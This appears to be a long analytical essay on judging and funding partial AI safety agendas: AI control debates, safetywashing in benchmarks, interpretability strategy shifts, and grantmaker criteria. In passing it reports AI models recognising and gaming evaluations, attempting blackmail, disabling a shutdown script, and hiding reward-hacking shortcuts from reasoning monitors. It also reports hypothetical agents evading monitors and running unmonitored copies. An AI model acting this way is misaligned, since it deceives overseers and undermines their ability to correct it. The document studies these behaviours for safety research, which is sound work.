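Ryan Greenblatt, who works on control, replied to Kulveit that the concern was real but probably not enough to make control harmful overall. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misbehavior was to avoid looking for it. He argued that a capable, power-seeking AI would probably sabotage research, manipulate people or secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. Nobody outside would see this, so he thought the choice was to "catch the internal issue or catch nothing".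 An escape was the only case where catching the problem late might cause a bigger public reaction, and he thought a weak AI was unlikely to escape and do obvious damage. He also expected control to prevent some catastrophes outright and to produce useful alignment work.

Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. He doubted that any laboratory would shut down after catching its new model committing sabotage. Aviation became safer because fatal accidents made governments act, even where the underlying problems were already known. He also expected incidents of every size, and thought even quite smart AIs would make mistakes when trying to be stealthy. Greenblatt doubted that there would be public accidents, especially deadly ones, before it was too late.

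A simple calculation shows how much depends on these points. Suppose an early AI tries to seize power and, without control, has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. If it fails, society stops it in public, and the scare lowers the risk of a later catastrophe from 50 to 40 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving both stages is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent. If control stops the AI and nobody hears about it, the chance is only 50 percent, so control makes survival less likely, as Kulveit argues.

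However, if the public would notice only a quarter of the failed attempts, the chance of survival without control drops to 49.9 percent, and control does very slightly better. Control also does as well as in Kulveit's best case if the laboratory publishes what it caught and this has at least 70 percent of the effect of a public scare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking such warnings and communicating them to policymakers.

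The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 partly support both Kulveit and Greenblatt. They affected real companies and were far from catastrophic, which fits Kulveit's prediction of a smooth range of incidents. But Anthropic described its cases in detail instead of hiding them, and it was slow to discover one of them, which supports Greenblatt's view that people miss a great deal when they aren't looking.

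Kulveit had compared control to a dam that holds back small floods but encourages people to build houses where a large flood will drown them. One commenter also objected on moral grounds that some houses already stand by the river, and that it seems "naïvely evil" to let them flood because of mistakes other people might make later. Kulveit said he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots. Greenblatt asked whether Kulveit would then favor letting anyone download an AI able to automate whole fields of research, since that should produce even more warning shots. Greenblatt expected such a release to kill many people and make it harder to slow AI development.

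A laboratory can both stop an attack and warn people about it. Given Kulveit's argument, a laboratory with a control agenda should commit, before it has anything embarrassing to report, to publishing what it catches.

### Speeding up capabilities along with safety

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* raised a different objection, that if control lets developers get useful research out of their AIs, the developers will use that research to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as to align it.

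Buck Shlegeris replied that this objection counts against almost anything that gives AI developers more options, and added, "Which isn't to say that it's wrong." He still thought that developing ways to get the same benefit from AI more safely was a good bet. The reader pointed out that if scheming made AIs obviously useless for research, fixing it would increase the incentive to build smarter ones. The reader also thought the objection applied to most alignment plans that don't include a pause in development.

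An objection that applies to many agendas can still be correct. But a funder who rejects control because of it should also reject most other work that makes AI more useful, including much alignment research.

The risk depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. Suppose building superintelligence would take eight more years and aligning it ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, superintelligence takes four years and alignment five, so superintelligence still arrives first. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but triples that of alignment research, alignment takes three years and four months and finishes in time. Soares argues that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, which would make the tripling harder to achieve.

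Control might produce such a difference. One commenter observed that preventing sabotage speeds up capability research only if the AIs would have sabotaged it. Another thought scheming AIs would be more likely to hold back on safety research than on capability research. The original objector wasn't convinced, because a superintelligence might wipe out early AIs just as it might wipe out people. A follow-up comment added that poor work on capabilities may be harder to hide, because progress there is easier to measure. Researchers could test this by telling an AI to do subtly bad work in both fields and comparing how often reviewers notice.

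Alignment research can also help capabilities more directly. Guest and colleagues note that safer products bring in money for training the next model, and that alignment findings can be useful in capabilities research. One team designing a new kind of language model wrote that its work would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues think such accidental contributions are probably small, because many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose. Researchers could share the riskiest findings only with people who work on safeguards, but then fewer people could check them.

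### Capability research under a safety label

Some work improves general capability and gets credit as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the title word as presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They tested dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

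| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | –0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | –0.67 |

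A laboratory could raise its scores on the first three by training a larger model, which it would probably do anyway. The choice of formula can also matter. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy on the same test. The measure with the higher correlation is useful for comparing two methods on one model but misleading for comparing different models.

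Later work has found the same problem in newer models, with some exceptions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same concept. The relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests measured something different from capability, but models that did well on them also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

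One widely used bias test shows how the confusion arises. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

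Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that asks models to identify unsafe behavior in records of an agent's actions. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of –0.44), though better at completing ordinary tasks. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only about 20 models, all from 2024 and 2025.

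When a safety property correlates highly with capability, developers will probably improve it anyway, so extra funding adds little even if the property is important. Properties that get worse as models become more capable are better candidates for extra work.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to report how their work affects capabilities as well as safety. The simplest way is to compare a model with and without the new method. If both safety and capability scores rise, the researchers should show that the new model scores higher on safety than an ordinary model with the same capability.

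### Who will behave differently?

An evaluator can look for all of these effects by asking who would behave differently if the agenda succeeded, and whether its authors would notice the change. The table applies these questions to the hypothetical monitor for AI agents that write a laboratory's code.

| Who | Possible change | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's managers | Cut human review and give agents more access | Staffing records and permission logs |
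| Its researchers | Use the agents mainly to build stronger models | Records of what the agents work on |
| Rival laboratories | Speed up to avoid falling behind | Release dates and research budgets |
| Government officials | Put off new rules because nothing has gone wrong | Incident reports and the responses to them |
| An owner with bad intentions | Trust agents with work that people would refuse | Possibly nowhere in public |

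An outside team that invents the monitor would see its detection rate and perhaps how many laboratories adopt it, but almost none of these records. The laboratory's own safety team could see the first two of these records, if its managers allow it. A funder can therefore make a grant conditional on a laboratory agreeing to share its permission logs from before and after it adopts the monitor.

Researchers should say in advance what would make them advise against using their own method. For example, researchers whose monitor halves the risk from each agent could withdraw their recommendation if the laboratory more than doubles the number of agents that can change safety code without human review.

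## Tracking progress when there is no finish line

A team that promises only to lower the risk can't fail the way a team does when it promises to solve alignment by 2030 and then doesn't. If its monitor misses most attacks, the team can reply that it still catches some. If no laboratory adopts the monitor, the team can reply that the next version may be cheaper. Such replies can be true every year and keep an agenda going indefinitely.

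A team should therefore agree to stop when its members would lower the risk more by doing something else. If it waits until the agenda achieves nothing, it will almost never stop. In the earlier example, the best guess was that one more team working on the monitor would lower the risk by 0.075 percentage points. If the first two years go badly and the estimate for further work drops to 0.02 points, while another project would lower the risk by 0.05, the team should switch, even though its monitor works.

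Such estimates are rough, and the people who make them often want the work to continue. Scientists have similar trouble judging theories, since they can nearly always explain away a result that doesn't fit. Two philosophers of science, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan, proposed ways to judge a line of research before anyone knows how it will end.

### New predictions or patches

Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), divides a research program into a core that its members refuse to give up and a belt of supporting assumptions that they change when observations contradict the theory. He accepted such changes but judged them by whether they led to predictions of new facts, and whether some of those predictions came true. Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Lakatos called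 a program with this kind of success progressive. In a degenerating program, the members only patch the theory after each failure.

Suppose the monitor for coding agents misses an attack because the agent spread a flaw across three files. The developers could add that attack to the monitor's training data, and the monitor would probably catch the same kind of attack next time. Or they could work out that the monitor fails because it reads one file at a time. They could then predict that it will also miss attacks spread over several days, which nobody has tried. They could also predict that showing it the agent's full history will fix both problems. If tests confirm these predictions, the developers have learned something that may help with the next model.

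Lakatos's standard was meant for judging theories, so it fits a partial agenda poorly in some respects. A safeguard can be valuable without teaching anyone much. Antivirus companies have long protected computers partly by adding each new virus to a list. That works when attacks are frequent and each does limited damage, but it can't protect anyone from a catastrophe that happens only once. A research program's predictions about neural networks can also be excellent but irrelevant to safety.

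A bigger problem is that Lakatos's standard has no time limit. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all elements are made of hydrogen, so their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him for a century, until physicists found that it is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Because research programs can recover like this, Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating one, provided its members kept an honest public record of its failures. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that under a standard with no time limit, nobody ever has to stop. A funder who expects dangerous AI within ten years therefore has to set one.

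### Working on an idea without relying on it

Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, which Lakatos tended not to do. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and Laudan thought scientists should accept the one that has solved the most important problems so far. Pursuing a theory means working on it, which can make sense if it has lately been solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved few overall. Many nineteenth-century chemists worked with John Dalton's atomic theory while doubting that atoms existed.

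The distinction is similar to the one between choosing what to research and deciding whether to proceed with a system. A method that has just gone from detecting no lies to detecting a fifth of them may deserve more researchers, but it can't support a safety case.

Laudan's rule for acceptance is too weak for a laboratory, though. He compares theories with each other and accepts the best one available, but the best available safeguard may still leave far too much risk.

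His rule for pursuit must also be applied with care, because the rate of progress depends on how it is measured. Suppose one monitor improves from catching 10 percent of attacks to 30 percent, and another from 90 percent to 93. The first gained more percentage points (20 versus 3), but the second removed a larger share of its misses (30 percent versus 22). Young agendas also tend to appear to progress quickly because researchers solve the easiest problems first. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing which agenda it favors, and check whether the latest gains came from problems about as hard as the ones that remain.

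### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Interpretability is a good test of these ideas because two leading laboratories have publicly changed their approach to it. The original program's central idea was that a neural network consists of parts people can understand. Individual neurons, the network's smallest units, seemed to contradict this. In a famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

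Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Besides explaining these cases, superposition suggested that the concepts could be separated again. The main tool for separating them was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Ideally, each item would correspond to one concept.

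Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's internal activity while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but Nanda and his colleagues feel that the first six months taught them little about whether the method would lead to an understandable account of a model. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how useful a slightly smaller error was.

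Most papers also made the error from inserting an autoencoder into a language model look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, disabling one layer raises it to 10, and replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version gives 2.2. The autoencoder has recovered 97.5 percent of the lost performance, but going from 2.2 to 2.0 by training alone could take many times the computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

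The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders could do. It had predicted that they would help detect a known concept in unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. They also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal or an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about a person. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the new strategy, Nanda says that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

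In Lakatos's terms, some of superposition's predictions had succeeded and others had failed, but better reproduction scores didn't test either kind. The team gave autoencoders lower priority because they weren't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. This was a judgment about how far to pursue autoencoders, and the team accepted that they still had uses.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which existing methods handle badly. The pivot of December 2025 was also a response to new opportunities. Models had begun to show behavior worth investigating, such as recognizing when they are being tested, and researchers had become better at planting a hidden goal in a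 model to test whether a method finds it.

### Tying a proxy task to a larger goal

In the new approach, researchers start with a theory of change and pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would make advanced AI safer. The goal concerns future models, so they usually can't measure progress toward it directly. Instead they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the goal. Nanda and his colleagues suggest asking whether success on the task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task.

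The main example is a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behavior in a model that already shows it.

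Anthropic's researchers used a technique called steering, in which they recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and took the difference. Subtracting that difference while the model worked made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into, did no better than this simple method.

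The true rate may not be 8 percent. Steering only partly solved the problem, and it might have caused some of the bad behavior by disrupting the model. Many of the differences the researchers tried stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to attempt blackmail. A team that measured only those mentions would have counted all of these differences as successes. Choosing whichever version produced the most blackmail would have been just as bad, because the researchers would have been selecting the result they were supposed to measure.

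The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish its math problems and to allow the shutdown. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt gave shutdown priority, and it always did. They needed no special tools, and the prediction could easily have failed.

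Open-ended exploration is still useful, but it needs a time limit. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, then looks for a proxy task that tests what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the work once, for another fixed period.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift toward work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey says this was partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while safety staff increasingly needed to know why models had misbehaved in real incidents. Lindsey also says that Claude's written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported the same of GPT-6 Astra, compared with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

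Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic's approach illustrates Laudan's distinction between pursuing a method and accepting it, since the company is developing the method and using it as one layer of defense without treating it as sufficient.

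An 18-month horizon also gives outsiders a date for checking the team's progress. By June 2028, they can ask which decisions about training or releasing a model would have been different without the team's tools, which they couldn't learn from a list of papers and discoveries.

### Does the measure displace understanding?

Researchers who choose work for its measurable payoff may stop looking for ideas that would change what they measure. Ngo raises a similar objection to planning research by its expected effects. According to Nanda and his colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

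One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask a measurable question, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes the model harder to jailbreak. They might have found nothing useful if they had started with a proxy task, and a limit of two weeks with one two-week extension could have ended the project before they found the pattern.

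The Google DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusual advantages. The group is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, so interesting discoveries come more easily, and it has shown good judgment about which ones to follow. Most researchers have neither that access nor that track record, so a long exploration is more likely to waste their time.

The team also says measurable tasks don't have to be narrow. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Success requires some understanding of the model. But even a good task can mislead. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test full of them and still miss a model that lies without making such statements.

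The defense is convincing for a group that would otherwise have no way to notice it was going wrong, as happened with the autoencoders. It's weaker as a rule for the whole field. If every group must show results in a few weeks, nobody will find things that take two months to find, so a funder with many grants could reasonably exempt a few from the time limit.

### Stopping too early

Work published since the pivot suggests that the field may have given up on neurons too soon. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The last layer of an old image model had looked almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

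Cammarata also examined a modern language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were still unexplained. An automated project in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

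If these results hold, interpretability could recover much as Prout's idea did. They cast doubt on the broader impression that nearly complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, but they don't show that Google DeepMind was wrong to cut back on autoencoders. That decision rested on poor performance in practical tasks, and autoencoders have even less to offer if neurons were never badly tangled. Knowing what each neuron does also isn't the same as knowing what the network will do. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong.

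### When the proxy improves and the problem gets worse

A proxy task can also stop tracking its goal because developers use it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for earning rewards without doing the task as intended was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product.

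According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The next table combines these figures, assuming that the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them.

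| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

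At the start, reading the reasoning was a fairly good way to find shortcuts, since the model mentioned almost nine out of ten. A team that checked the method then and trusted it afterward would have missed the change. Google could detect it because it also had the solutions, which the model couldn't change just by writing different thoughts. Researchers who study hidden goals often have no second source of evidence like this, so they should be especially reluctant to train a model against the measure they rely on.

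### Rules to fix in advance

A team can avoid some of these mistakes by writing down its milestones and stopping rules before it has results to defend. The table gives a possible set, with example numbers, for the project that monitors coding agents.

| Rule | Error it risks |
|---|---|
| Drop a new method if it loses to the simplest one on two proxy tasks | Losing a method that would have won on stronger models |
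| Give open-ended work two weeks and one extension | Ending a project that needed two months |
| Predict results on untried kinds of attack, and rethink the approach after three wrong predictions | Rewarding timid predictions, or abandoning a monitor that works well with regular patches |
| Replace the proxy task if gains on it don't carry over to attacks written by outsiders | Blaming the task when the method is at fault |
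| Investigate if warnings fall but an independent count of attacks doesn't | Wasting time on chance variation |
| Stop relying on the monitor when agents can plan one attack in ten silently | Acting too late because agents conceal the ability |
| Move the team if another project looks twice as valuable for two reviews in a row | Losing hard-won skills because of a poor estimate |

No rule avoids both stopping good work and continuing bad work. Suppose a good agenda has a 40 percent chance of reaching its milestone each year, and a poor one has a 10 percent chance of reaching it by luck. A funder stops any agenda that misses every milestone in its first few years. If the years are independent, the chances of each error are as follows.

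| Misses before stopping | Stops a good agenda | Continues a poor agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 4 | 13% | 34% |

The best choice depends on how common good agendas are and how bad each error is. If 30 percent of agendas are good and the two errors are equally bad, the funder should stop after two misses. If stopping a good agenda is three times as bad, waiting for four or five misses works best. Neither answer includes the cost of the extra years, which would favor stopping sooner. An easier milestone would let through more good agendas but also more poor ones.

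Milestones also tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure. Anthropic sets a good example by archiving the original wording of each safety roadmap goal that it completes or substantially changes. Its goal for finding jailbreaks had a date and a test. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment, although it is meant to cover some of the company's highest priorities. Counting jailbreaks is much easier than measuring whether a model has the right goals. A team that can't yet write a test for its most important aim should still list the aim and set a date for having a test.

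Someone outside the project should decide whether it has met a milestone. The team can change a stopping rule that turns out to be foolish, but it should record the old rule, the new one and the reason before it sees the next results. It should also say what each rule would stop, such as a single method or the whole agenda. Google DeepMind gave up most of its work on one tool but kept its interpretability researchers, who applied their skills to other problems. It would have lost those skills under a rule that ended the whole agenda when one method failed.

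Finally, a stopping rule can specify what evidence would justify starting again. For example, a laboratory that stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in 2025 might have agreed to reconsider if other researchers could explain most of the neurons in a large model and use the explanations to predict what the model does in new situations. Cammarata's results would then have met the first half of the condition, and the laboratory would know to test the second half next.

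## How funders choose among partial agendas

Three large programs that fund technical research ask applicants for a well-defined problem, a believable plan and a connection to some risk from advanced AI. None of them requires applicants to describe how their work could lead to a full solution to alignment.

### What three funders ask for

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, published a *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research in early 2025. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favorites, including tests of AI control, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots"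 for aligning superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy justified its list of research topics by describing two threats. The first is that AI agents at roughly human level gain influence over business, government or the military while pursuing goals their developers never intended. The second is that the same thing happens with superintelligence. Open Philanthropy wrote that many techniques that might help with the first threat will probably stop working as AI advances, and it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working. It thought addressing the second threat required fundamental research, yet it advised applicants with a choice of topics to avoid the moonshots.

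A funder may set a high bar for an important topic because most proposals on it are poor or because good ones are hard to recognize. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list favored areas its evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance. A low place on such a list is therefore weak evidence against an agenda.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) set separate conditions for each research area. A test of AI control needed a team to build safeguards, a strong opposing team to attack them, and tasks that resemble valuable work but give a malicious model a chance to do harm. A method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge had to withstand an attacker with full access to the model's internals. Proposals to improve a model's worst behavior had to change the model itself, because monitors have defects too. Such conditions make an informative result more likely, but they don't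 show how much risk the result would remove.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a recruitment page from a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that the technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. That is almost four times what the funder expected to spend through the call, so a large share of the money may have been awarded through routes that the published conditions don't describe. Later calls covered AI governance (*Request for Proposals*, due in January 2026) and biosecurity (*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, due in May).

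Britain's AI Security Institute runs a more formal competition, the Alignment Project, with money from governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, averages about £450,000 per funded project.

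UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two aims: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is close to AI control and the second to alignment in the narrower sense. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage. The table pairs each criterion with an important question it doesn't answer.

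| Criterion | What applicants should show | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the program's aims | How likely the threat is |
| Feasibility | A realistic method, schedule and budget | How much risk a success would remove |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement | Whether an incremental improvement would help more |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use | Whether laboratories will accept the cost |
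| Team capability | The skills and record to deliver | Whether another team would do the work anyway |

The five criteria include neither sufficiency nor marginal contribution, although an applicant who fills a gap in existing knowledge is probably doing something that others aren't. The innovation criterion could exclude some valuable work. For example, a team that made an existing monitor half as expensive might persuade several laboratories to adopt it, but would have trouble presenting this as a novel approach.

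About one in eight applicants passed the first stage, and about three in five of those received funding. Most of the selection therefore depended on short statements of at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a UK AISI researcher on their theory of change, plan and budget. A panel that did not include these advisers judged the resulting proposals, and each partner in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes.

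One winner is LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, the system without goals of its own. Dung and Mai thought public money might suit it better than private money. Another team, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The team will also examine whether this predictability helps developers steer a model toward better behavior. That question matters more for safety, because a predictable training method can still produce a misaligned model.

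Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reported that when the government announced the grants in February 2026, it expected to open a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar program in 2026 unlikely. A team that had planned its next two years around the second round would need other funding, so applicants should treat a funder's future calls as uncertain.

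Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, comes closest to asking about sufficiency. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers two tiers of grants, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. Its accompanying agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three aims: to understand and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their overseers or that interact with each other.

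Schmidt Sciences states in its agenda that current alignment techniques are insufficient. It asks what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a safety case, and what evidence would show that the detector isn't reliable enough. It also asks which kinds of oversight still work when several evaluators make the same errors. It thus treats sufficiency as a subject for research and doesn't expect each project to achieve it.

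Funders can reasonably judge a proposal by its marginal contribution, since that is what a grant buys and a single applicant can't know what everybody else's work will add up to. But somebody else has to assess the total. A funder could publish a short account of which threats its grants cover, which they leave uncovered, and what would still have to go right if every project succeeded.

### The best set of grants

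Scoring applications one at a time can produce a poor set of grants even if every score is accurate. Suppose a funder has $2 million and four proposals that cost $1 million each.

- Team A has a 50 percent chance of building a detector for lies.
- Team B has an independent 40 percent chance of building an equally good one.
- Team C has a 30 percent chance of building a test for sabotage.
- Team D would make the detector cheap to run, which would raise the chance that laboratories adopt it from 40 to 90 percent.

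The test for sabotage also has a 40 percent chance of adoption. Each tool would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if laboratories used it, but having two detectors would be no better than having one. On its own, A is worth 0.20 points, B 0.16 and C 0.12. D is worth nothing on its own because it makes a detector cheaper, and only A or B would provide one.

| Grants | Calculation | Expected reduction in risk |
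|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 points |
| A and C | 0.20 + 0.12 | 0.32 points |
| B and D | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 points |
| A and D | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 points |

A and B have the highest individual scores but make the worst pair in the table. B adds less alongside A because both might solve the same problem, just as a second safeguard adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. The best pair is A and D, even though D scores zero on its own, because D multiplies what A achieves.

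With a third million, the funder should add B to A and D, for a total of 0.63 points, rather than C, for 0.57. Without D, though, C added more to A than B did. The choice between B and C therefore depends on the other grants, and fixed scores can't settle it. A panel can still use individual scores to make a shortlist, provided that it looks for proposals like D before discarding the low scorers and then compares whole sets.

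The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a process in which several recommenders each estimate how the value of another dollar to each applicant changes as that applicant gets more. They simulate how the money would be divided, discuss the result and adjust their estimates. These estimates can show that an applicant's second million is worth less than its first. They don't directly show that funding one applicant is worth more once another has a grant, so the recommenders have to notice that in discussion.

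The procedure favors grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone finds acceptable. The Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work, has used an average instead. Its managers score applications from –5 to +5, and as of 2025, its most recent threshold was an average of 2.9. Three scores of 3 would pass, while scores of 5, 3 and –1 would average 2.3 and fail.

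Averaging evaluators' scores works poorly when they disagree because they expect different futures, since a project that is excellent in one future and useless in the others may fill a gap in the portfolio. Averaging works better when a negative score comes from an evaluator who has noticed that the project could do harm. A fund can distinguish these cases by asking evaluators to score the chance of harm separately from the chance of achieving nothing.

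### Finding excellent projects and distrusting high scores

A portfolio can also be poor because nobody proposed the best projects. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than the funder's bar, the least valuable grant it would still make. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one worth ten times as much gains the equivalent of $9 million, while moving it to one worth 1.5 times as much gains only $500,000. By this reasoning, a funder shouldn't spend long on borderline applications.

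Stein-Perlman also thinks grantmakers put too much effort into ranking projects within an area and too little into comparing areas. In his view, a typical project in a great area is more than ten times as good as a typical one in a mediocre area. If so, a funder could rank 50 interpretability proposals perfectly and still miss most of the value it could have gained by funding a different area. He says many of his observations come more from reasoning in advance than from experience, so the factor of ten is an informed guess.

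His other main warning is about the winner's curse, which means that the options that look best tend to be ones the evaluator has overestimated. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally expensive proposals are worth twice the bar, the other 90 are worth half of it, and a reviewer judges each correctly 80 percent of the time. The reviewer will approve 8 good proposals and 18 poor ones. Every approved proposal looks worth twice the bar, but their average value is 0.96 times the bar, so the funder would do slightly better to keep the money for its usual grants. Reviewing more carefully and attracting a larger share of good proposals both help.

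### When several funders back the same area

The curse is worse for a funder who sees only proposals that others have turned down. If the first reviewer's fund pays for everything the reviewer approved, 2 good proposals and 72 poor ones remain. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are independent would approve about 16 of them, and their average value would be only 0.65 times the bar. A proposal that a well-informed funder has rejected therefore needs stronger evidence, unless the rejection had nothing to do with quality.

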